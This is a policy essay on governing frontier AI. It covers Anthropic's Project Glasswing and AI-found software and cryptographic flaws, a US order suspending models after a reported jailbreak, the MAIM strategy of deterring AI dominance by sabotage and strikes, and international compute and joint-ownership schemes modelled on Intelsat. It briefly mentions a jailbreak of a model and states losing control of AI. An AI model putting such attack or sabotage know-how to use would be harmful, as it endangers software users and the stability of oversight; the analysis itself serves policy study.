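
Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 because its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

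Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all headquartered in the United States. They were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

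In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is sensible when places are scarce, since a repair by one big supplier protects all its customers, but it favours organisations that are already large. Several partners sell security products, and others compete with Anthropic or own the cloud services through which it sells its models.

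Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, while OpenAI was vetting security researchers for a less restricted version of its model. An advantage in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now it also depends on permission from an AI company. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and people to need the most advanced tools, far more than the 200 partners it started with.

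In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access, to which security teams can apply. Applications are fairer than invitations, but Anthropic still judges them. In April it had suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that later model was also open only to organisations the company had vetted.

### Foreign governments and the June order

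European banks and governments rely on much of the software that Mythos had found flaws in, but for weeks no EU institution could see the findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank pressed for access and Commission officials flew to San Francisco. The EU's AI Act gave them no power to demand access. By early June Anthropic had offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two were still working out the conditions.

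Europe had some bargaining power because Anthropic had a competitor. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that OpenAI had already offered the Commission its own new model. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral had also begun work on a European alternative. Competition therefore acted as a check on Anthropic and OpenAI, although both were American companies subject to the same government.

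On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in America and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a jailbreak of Fable 5, and it said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew more.

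Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", and at the end of June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the US government had approved.

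The order showed how quickly a government can withdraw a hosted model, which is an advantage if the model turns out to be dangerous. It also cut off defenders, including American ones, but did nothing to stop attackers who used other tools. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the American approach as volatile.

Other countries worried mainly about depending on the United States. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo written with the Carnegie Endowment after a workshop in June, found that foreign reactions focused on the American "kill switch" and strengthened the case for national control of AI. A government that fears being cut off has a reason to build its own model or adopt an open one, so an order meant to prevent proliferation may encourage it. The memo suggests that the United States could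 offer reliable access in return for security commitments, but adds that many countries do not see it as a credible long-term partner.

### How many flaws got fixed

The best public measure of what the head start achieved is the project's record on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck published a critical review of that record, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's models had reported 37,966 possible flaws, but Anthropic's public ledger listed only 7,349. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the breakdown.

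| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Between September and November, the ledger grew by 4,613 entries, but the number marked fixed rose by only 15.

The figure of 217 undercounts repairs, though. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a fix, or 12% of the 5,087 it had reported. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this higher count includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. The higher count still leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own software, which may be much of the benefit. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws.

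Even the higher figure suggests a serious backlog. If all 629 fixes came after the launch in April, maintainers were releasing about three a day, and at that rate the other 4,458 would take about four years. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Users also have to install each fix before it protects them.

The main shortage is of people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws. Outside firms confirmed 94% of those they examined, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers and may contain more false alarms, which leave volunteers less time for real flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote that 19 of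 the 25 Anthropic reports he assessed were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor.

The duplicates may be the most worrying part of the record. VulnCheck attributes them to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, people outside the project could find many of the flaws, and attackers could have found them too. However, VulnCheck had traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Either the flaws were less useful than Anthropic feared or attackers had not yet caught up.

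### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery was more sensitive than any single software flaw, but the companies said it posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

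The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods, the names of the affected algorithms or the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

This secrecy is defensible because changing the world's cryptography takes years, and a published method could endanger almost everybody by helping attackers long before everyone had switched. In July Anthropic had published two other attacks, on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of a common cipher, because neither affected any system in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the details.

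However, two companies and one government applied that rule on behalf of everyone who uses the internet. Early knowledge of a weakness could help the United States protect its own networks, and in principle could also help American intelligence agencies read other countries' messages. The companies report no such use, but foreign governments have no way to check. The companies don't mention telling any other government themselves, which left the US government to decide when its allies would learn more.

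The discovery also shows that secrecy has limits. If two laboratories found such weaknesses independently, a third could too, and the companies noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages may be able to read them later, even if the sender has since switched to a safer standard.

### The case against denial

Several writers argue that keeping powerful AI from most people is the wrong aim. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most systematic case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that non-proliferation, which for them includes export controls, licences to build AI and bans on open weights, gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. To the extent that it works, it leaves a few companies supplying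 everyone. Many products would then share the flaws of the same few models, much as the many machines running Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let computer worms spread.

They also think that denying access fails suddenly, because a society that has relied on secrecy has no other defence once the weights leak. They would rather build *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and place most defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email provider can check the sender and the links.

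Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gives denial a limited role in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first model with a new ability is usually expensive to build, but others can match it as costs fall. She argues that society should use the time in between, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*, to prepare. In August 2026, more than 100 companies made a similar point about cybersecurity in an open letter, warning of a "limited window" for strengthening defences. Axios covered the letter in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

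A buffer protects people only if they can build and install a defence before it ends. Chip controls, better security and delayed release of weights can all lengthen it, and differential access can make preparation faster. If a developer uses a model internally in secret, outsiders lose part of the buffer, because they don't start preparing until they learn what the model can do. Early disclosure of an ability is therefore valuable even when the developer should not release the model.

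Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes building the defences deliberately, an approach his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) calls "d/acc", short for defensive (or decentralised) acceleration. He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them, such as secure software, clean indoor air and early detection of epidemics. In 2025 he added a possible emergency brake, under which large AI chips would need weekly approval from several international bodies. Each approval would cover all such chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only a rival's chips.

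In his 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier" on which a few companies choose who may do research. He thinks safety comes from many people finding and correcting errors, as in aviation and medicine. He proposes a research commons with its own large supply of compute, access to the best models, and public and charitable funding. He rejects "openness at all costs", but does not say who would decide what the commons could publish.

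Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that no party should monopolise intelligence, even for safety. He points out that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but in hindsight pursuing them did too much harm. He doubts that centralised control would ever lead to a decentralised future, and wants developers and governments to test the risks and their safeguards instead of aiming for perfect safety.

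### When no defence is ready in time

The most serious reply to all these writers is that some attacks move faster than any defence. An engineered pandemic is the standard example. If infections doubled every three days, one case would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Real epidemics slow as people stay at home or become immune, but the calculation shows how little time there might be. In 2020 Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

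Narayanan and Kapoor's second line of defence would have to be in place before such an attack. Companies that make DNA could refuse suspicious orders, cities could monitor sewage for unknown viruses, and governments could stock good masks and improve ventilation. Buterin favours several of these measures. They would also work against natural diseases, so they are worth having even if the fears about AI prove exaggerated. Until they exist, giving everyone a model that can design a pandemic virus would be reckless, and a buffer of six to nine months is too short to build them worldwide.

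Konwinski and Barak are right that a company should not decide alone which dangers justify restriction. But a legitimate authority would still have to decide what to do about a model that could help a few people kill millions. Barak's demand for evidence is hard to apply to such a model, because the clearest evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Trials with harmless substitutes for real pathogens could provide some evidence.

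Cybersecurity is a better case for resilience, since a company can sometimes write and distribute a software fix within days. But some hospital machines and industrial controllers rarely get updates. The cryptographic weaknesses fall in between, because a replacement exists but installing it everywhere is slow.

Resilience also does much less to prevent domination. Better masks and software make it harder for anyone to attack, including a would-be dictator, but they don't give others a say over the most capable models. The Cosmos Institute hopes that medical licensing bodies, insurers and public buyers could at least force laboratories to satisfy many demanding customers. It concedes that frontier AI would still be concentrated in a few laboratories.

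### What states would have to agree

An agreement on access would need a common way of deciding which models to restrict. The decision should depend on what a model can do, as measured in trials that more than one government accepts, and the rules should cover models that developers use only internally. Members would set a minimum security standard for the weights at each level of danger. Testers from other member states could try to break in and report only whether they succeeded, which would reveal less than a full inspection.

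Publishing weights needs stricter rules than hosted access because the effects cross borders and nobody can reverse them. Members could require notice and a joint assessment before anyone releases the weights of a model above a certain capability level. To keep these restrictions from creating a permanent monopoly, members should also say when each one ends, for example once defences are in place or equally capable models are widely available.

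Defenders in every member state would need a fair way to get access, with published criteria, a right of appeal, and no exclusion based on nationality alone. A government may need to suspend a model in an emergency, as Washington believed it did in June, but it should have to give the other members its reasons. The suspension could lapse after 30 days unless they agreed to extend it, as emergency changes to training limits do in the MIRI draft. Reliable access might also persuade states to join.

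The hardest terms to agree on would concern discoveries like those in cryptography. A company that tells only its own government gives that government an advantage over all the others, but if it tells a hundred governments, the secret will probably leak. A compromise might be to tell every member's national cybersecurity agency on the same day which systems to replace and by when, while keeping the method within a small group. Intelligence services would resist even this. The United States already has a formal procedure for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep for spying, and other powers have similar reasons to keep some.

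These arrangements could all fail if one capable state did not join. If China did not join, for example, an agreement among America and its allies could delay the release of a dangerous model only until a Chinese laboratory published an equivalent.

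## Deterring a bid for dominance by threat of sabotage

If a rival refuses to accept limits on AI, a state could threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a plan around such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no great power would let another turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

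MAIM is meant to stop any state from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. It would do little about terrorists, who have no large data centres to lose and may not fear retaliation. The plan therefore has a second part, nonproliferation, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips and guard model weights, and AI companies would build in safeguards against misuse. CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's action fund, recommended both parts to the US government, along with a third on national competitiveness.

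The two parts have conflicting security requirements. Laboratories have to keep terrorists out, but MAIM works only if rival states can see into AI projects and damage them. Hendrycks accordingly gives priority to stopping criminals and disloyal staff, which corresponds to the third or fourth of RAND's five security levels, and considers protection against the most capable states much less important. This leaves little room for error, because a state that can get in to corrupt a model can probably also copy it, and might then lose the weights to somebody else.

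### From spying to missiles

Under MAIM, states would begin with mild measures and escalate only if a rival ignored them. The table combines the plan's steps with a longer list from Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which also includes assassinating leading researchers.

| Step | Example | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies read a laboratory's code and plans | It stops nothing by itself |
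| Covert sabotage | Intruders corrupt a training run, or hired criminals cut fibre-optic cables | The victim may take it for an accident and miss the warning |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers shut down a data centre | The victim can repair the damage and improve its defences |
| Conventional strike | Missiles hit data centres or their power plants | People may die, and the victim may strike back |
| Nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere | The pulse destroys electronics across a wide area | It could start a nuclear war |

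The plan sets several conditions for keeping this stable:

- States tell each other in advance what would provoke them and how they might respond.
- They build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid hardening AI projects so heavily that only extreme force could stop them.
- They learn to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI.
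- They gradually replace spying with inspections. An AI inspector might examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules.

The main trigger would be an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, so sabotage can work even if the victim never learns who did it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is limited because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

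MAIM can succeed only if states see a rival's lead as a threat to their survival, detect it in time, and can disable the project without starting a war.

### Whether leaders would feel threatened

If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such AI peacefully. Rivals would also have reason to fear that the leading state might lose control of its AI. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that, if the United States alone built superintelligence, China would expect to lose nearly all its power, with the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power.

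There are two main reasons for doubt. First, nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise, even for a superintelligence. A state can disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of its warheads might still leave dozens. Second, leaders may not take the threat seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence, and that disbelief would also make a preventive war less likely. They doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. A government that thought its survival depended on this race would be unlikely to loosen them.

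Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies don't need convincing, since spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are already their job. They add that strategic ideas can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a good answer for espionage and minor sabotage, but missile strikes need the approval of political leaders, who would have to believe in the threat themselves.

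China might also expect to catch up, as its laboratories have usually done within months. But *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. If so, followers' recent success in catching up could give them false confidence.

### Whether they could see it coming

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that detection is the weakest part of the plan. He points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had cost far less than its American equivalents. Research is also spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying could raise tensions too, because a government that catches a foreign agent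 can't easily tell whether the agent came to monitor its research or steal it.

Even good intelligence would often mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and analysts correctly identify 90% of them but wrongly flag 10% of the others. They would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. If they demanded stronger evidence, they might flag only about 10 harmless projects but miss 25 of the real bids. The risk of error is a strong argument for starting with small measures, because a state can apologise for a mistaken cyberattack more easily than for a mistaken missile strike.

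It is also unclear what would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while MAIM has none. A country could automate its research gradually and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already have begun this process.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. States could also clarify their limits through regular talks. But a rival's automated research might leave no visible sign, unlike a power grid failure. The time a state would have to respond is also disputed. The critic David Abecassis fears that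 a recursion could finish in days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give it months or years.

### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Frontier AI currently depends on huge, hot data centers that are difficult to hide or bury. Hendrycks and Khoja add that AI laboratories have poor security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on better models. If China convincingly claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the US military might stop trusting that model even if China hadn't damaged anything.

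But the damage might not last. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could do enough damage. A state could protect training by spreading it across many sites or moving it underground. A developer whose data centre was destroyed would also keep its knowledge and any copies of the weights stored elsewhere, so it could resume work once it had enough chips.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by Abecassis, raises a further problem, which is that MAIM may not threaten a large enough penalty to deter a state. RAND researchers made the same point, arguing that a state that gives up its project under threat loses the same thing it would lose in an attack.

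A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose winning is worth *V*, the project costs *C*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *s*. Ignoring any other losses, a bid is worth making if

(1 − *s*) × *V* > *C*.

If the prize is worth 100 times the cost of the project, sabotage must succeed more than 99% of the time to make the bid unattractive. A serious risk of war would deter far more effectively, but then MAIM would depend on the danger that its step-by-step approach is meant to reduce.

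Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The threat would force that state to spend heavily on protection and might push it towards less alarming research methods. If the state refused all talks and inspections, others would know what it intended. These benefits are real, but they would slow and expose a bid for dominance rather than deter it.

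A state that protects its AI projects from sabotage could make a dispute more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on mild forms of sabotage to keep a dispute under control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which it considers dangerously unstable.

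### Whether it would start a war

In *The Three Filters*, a 2026 essay, Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a superpower about to lose the race would see defeat as equivalent to losing all its major cities, so it would not stop at covert sabotage. If the rival had hardened its projects against sabotage, the losing side might attack the whole electrical grid, support a coup or invade. Amadori sees strong pressures towards escalation and nothing strong enough to prevent a nuclear war.

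That last claim goes too far, because fear of nuclear war is a strong restraint. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think leaders might take the risk, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. If so, the danger would be greatest when MAIM's main trigger had clearly occurred.

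Taiwan makes this harder to contain. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war because of the island's chip factories. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less extreme if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

Much also depends on how the victim responds. The American public would probably prefer a settlement to a nuclear war, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But hawks in Washington might see any concession as weakness, or assume China was bluffing because it had issued many "final warnings" before.

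Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that without agreed steps, frightened states would attack earlier and with worse information. This is partly right, since the temptation to attack would exist even if no one had named it. But their plan also recommends keeping data centres exposed and treating attacks on them as legitimate self-defence. Those recommendations would change how states behave, so they need their own justification.

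### A one-in-four chance

Delaney combines these questions into three estimates. The first is the 70% chance that China would feel mortally threatened. If it did, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, they give

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

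These are one researcher's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result to 39%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 15%. The result estimates only whether threats would slow AI down. Whether a slowdown would be good depends, in Delaney's view, on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one compares a future shared with China to one dominated by the United States.

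Even successful deterrence would protect some people much better than others. Only a few states could seriously threaten American or Chinese data centres, and the rest would have to hope that those few kept each other in check. MAIM would not protect citizens whose own government uses AI against them. And if the leaders slow down for years, more states and companies will reach their level, so the nonproliferation half of the plan would need to be stronger.

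Amadori would rather have states agree to stop or slow the development of superintelligence, with enough supervision to show that nobody is cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification eventually, but they doubt that suspicious rivals would accept a halt without the means to detect and stop violations. The two positions may be closer than they sound, since the MIRI draft treaty permits attacks on forbidden projects as a last resort. The main disagreement is whether threats should help to create an agreement or only enforce an existing one.

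### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a proposal posted on an online forum in 2026, would have states build deterrence into a shared institution. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would concentrate most frontier compute in a few monitored sites, starting with today's largest training centres. All AI research above a compute threshold would have to happen there, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. The organisation would monitor how its AI systems interacted with the outside world and share the technologies they produced. It could use the most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against misuse.

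Member states would receive computing time under quotas that took account of population and need. This goes beyond MAIM, which could leave the United States with most of the world's chips. As trust grew, members would regain control of more compute to run approved models.

Three sets of actors could halt dangerous work.

| Who acts | What they can do | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Cut off a member's access to the best models, then to all advanced models, then to computing power | A share of members that rises with the severity of the penalty |
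| A group of members | Switch off computing sites remotely | About 30% of members, though the proposal allows for a higher figure |
| A single capable state | Attack a site, with missiles as a last resort | Nobody |

The organisation's early structure would follow the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries under a common executive. National ministers and a parliamentary assembly could check that executive. The proposal cites the Community as evidence that states can build such bodies fast, since it began work about 15 months after its members signed the treaty. But they were already on the same side in the Cold War, so it is a weak precedent for an institution that would include the United States and China.

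### Tyranny or paralysis

The forum proposal would let a minority force everyone to stop, whereas a veto in the UN Security Council blocks action. A would-be tyrant could not avoid a shutdown just by winning over a majority, but states with selfish or mistaken objections could shut down harmless work.

An example with invented figures shows how much the voting rule matters. Suppose 20 members decide independently whether to vote to stop the work. If the work is harmless, each has a 10% chance of voting to stop it. If someone is trying to seize power, each has a 50% chance, because some members will be afraid, bribed or unconvinced.

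| Votes needed to halt | Chance of halting harmless work | Chance of halting a real seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 6 (30%) | 1% | 98% |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost zero | 41% |

The 30% rule does very well here. A single veto would paralyse the organisation, while a majority rule would miss most seizures of power. However, the risk of a mistaken halt grows with repeated votes. If members voted separately every month, the chance of at least one mistaken halt in a year would be about 13%.

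States don't decide independently, either. Six allies that always voted together would in effect share a single veto, and they could threaten to use it to gain leverage in unrelated disputes over trade or territory. A superpower could protect its project by keeping 14 other members loyal or frightened, leaving only five to object.

Mistakenly halting new training for a month might do little harm if everyone paused together. It would be far more serious if an outsider continued in secret, or if the halted sites also ran models that hospitals, banks and cyberdefences needed every hour. The organisation could reduce this risk with separate switches, so that 30% could pause training but shutting down existing services would take a larger share.

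Voting rules would also matter less if one country physically controlled the sites. An organisation that began with the largest existing centres would put much of its hardware in the United States, whereas the 1946 plan for atomic energy spread the plants among several countries. Under the forum proposal, the other members would have to trust that their off switches still worked after the host's engineers had tried to remove them. If the switches failed, only states with long-range missiles could act, and they would face the same risk of war as under MAIM. Many vetoes would therefore protect members fairly well against the organisation's own staff, but much less well against a superpower that hosted the machines.

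The most dangerous part of the proposal may be how the organisation would be created. The author wants France, Britain and other willing states to strengthen their nuclear forces and warn early about the kinds of AI development they would not tolerate. The warnings would apply even to allies and would be backed by measures ranging from trade restrictions to, in the extreme, missile strikes. The author notes that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But those two countries were already at war, so the example is weak evidence of how the United States would react to a French missile aimed at a data centre in Tennessee. The author is uncertain whether the approach would do more good than harm.

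## AI projects owned by several states

The multi-sovereign deterrence plan would pool most of the world's frontier compute under joint control and keep missiles in reserve. Other proposals would have several governments own an AI developer together, without basing the arrangement on military threats. Joint ownership could address both uncontrolled spread and monopoly control. If a handful of guarded data centres did all the frontier training, thieves would have fewer places to break into and fewer staff to bribe. Because several governments would own those data centres, none could easily use the results to rule the others.

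These two aims conflict, however. Each new owner brings officials and engineers who may learn how the model works, so adding owners to check the project's power also adds ways for it to leak. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Several of the other spies were American, so a purely national project can leak too.

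How a joint project affects the risks of monopoly control and uncontrolled spread depends heavily on whether it would replace all others. An *exclusive project* comes with a ban or near-ban on frontier training elsewhere, while an *added competitor* joins the companies and countries already developing frontier AI.

### Five designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed the oldest of the five main designs in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Under their design, which is now mostly of historical interest, one laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to build advanced AI. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill described a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. He expects many details of his design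 to be wrong.

Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes the loosest design, which would let governments and private investors everywhere buy shares in AI companies. Abecassis and colleagues offer a blueprint for middle powers, countries other than the United States and China that have real economic or diplomatic weight.

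| | MAGIC | Intelsat-style project | US-led partnership | Open Global Investment | Middle-power project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all states | The US and eight allies; others can buy in | The US, allies and companies | Any investor, including governments | Middle powers |
| Money | Member states | Members, in proportion to their shares; companies can invest | Governments and companies | Share sales | Members' money, compute, data and staff |
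| Location of compute | One site in a neutral country | Half in the US, half in other founding states | The US | Several countries, if security allows | A few main sites in member countries |
| Votes | Not specified | By shares held; the US has 52% | The US decides and consults the others | By number and class of shares | For the founders to settle |
| Who gets the model | Members get scientific results first, and perhaps general AI later | Countries that obey the rules can buy access | Members, through hosted access or licensed weights | Customers, subject to the host country's rules | For the founders to settle; probably licensed |
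| Rival projects | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Members need approval above 10^27 FLOP | Gradually absorbed through control of chips | Allowed in one version, suppressed in another | Allowed |

### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains why the United States chose to work with partners. The government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in poorer countries. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from owning a network that served mainly rich countries.

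In August 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, a satellite communications organization. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they got the service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other firms to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

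Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which Intelsat estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls also counted, which raised the American share because of calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined.

But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

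The American share later fell because the first agreements were temporary. Both sides expected America's technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted unfavourable terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and included an assembly in which each country had one vote.

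Intelsat never had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. Domestic satellites, regional networks and fibre-optic cables later took more of the business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat shows that governments can set up a jointly owned body quickly, since its interim agreements came two years after the American law that started the process. It is weaker evidence that such a body can restrain its strongest member. If the United States had seized the satellites, other countries could still have laid cables, but a state that seized the first superintelligence might leave its partners with no alternative.

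The promise to renegotiate might also be worth less in AI. MacAskill would postpone the final terms until five years after the project builds artificial general intelligence, or until 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the leading member's advantage may have grown instead of shrinking, and that member might no longer need anyone else's consent. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that America's allies would start with more leverage than they had in 1964, because the best AI chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

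### When one member can decide alone

Under weighted voting, a member can pass a motion alone if it has enough votes, and can block one alone if all the other members' votes together are too few to pass it.

| Member's share of votes | If a motion needs more than half | If a motion needs two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Decides alone | Decides alone |
| 52% | Decides alone | Can block but not decide alone |
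| 40% | Can do neither | Can block but not decide alone |
| 30% | Can do neither | Can do neither |

Cutting a member's share from 52% to 40% would therefore end its control of ordinary business but leave it a veto over major decisions. The other members could outvote it on major decisions only if its share fell to a third or less.

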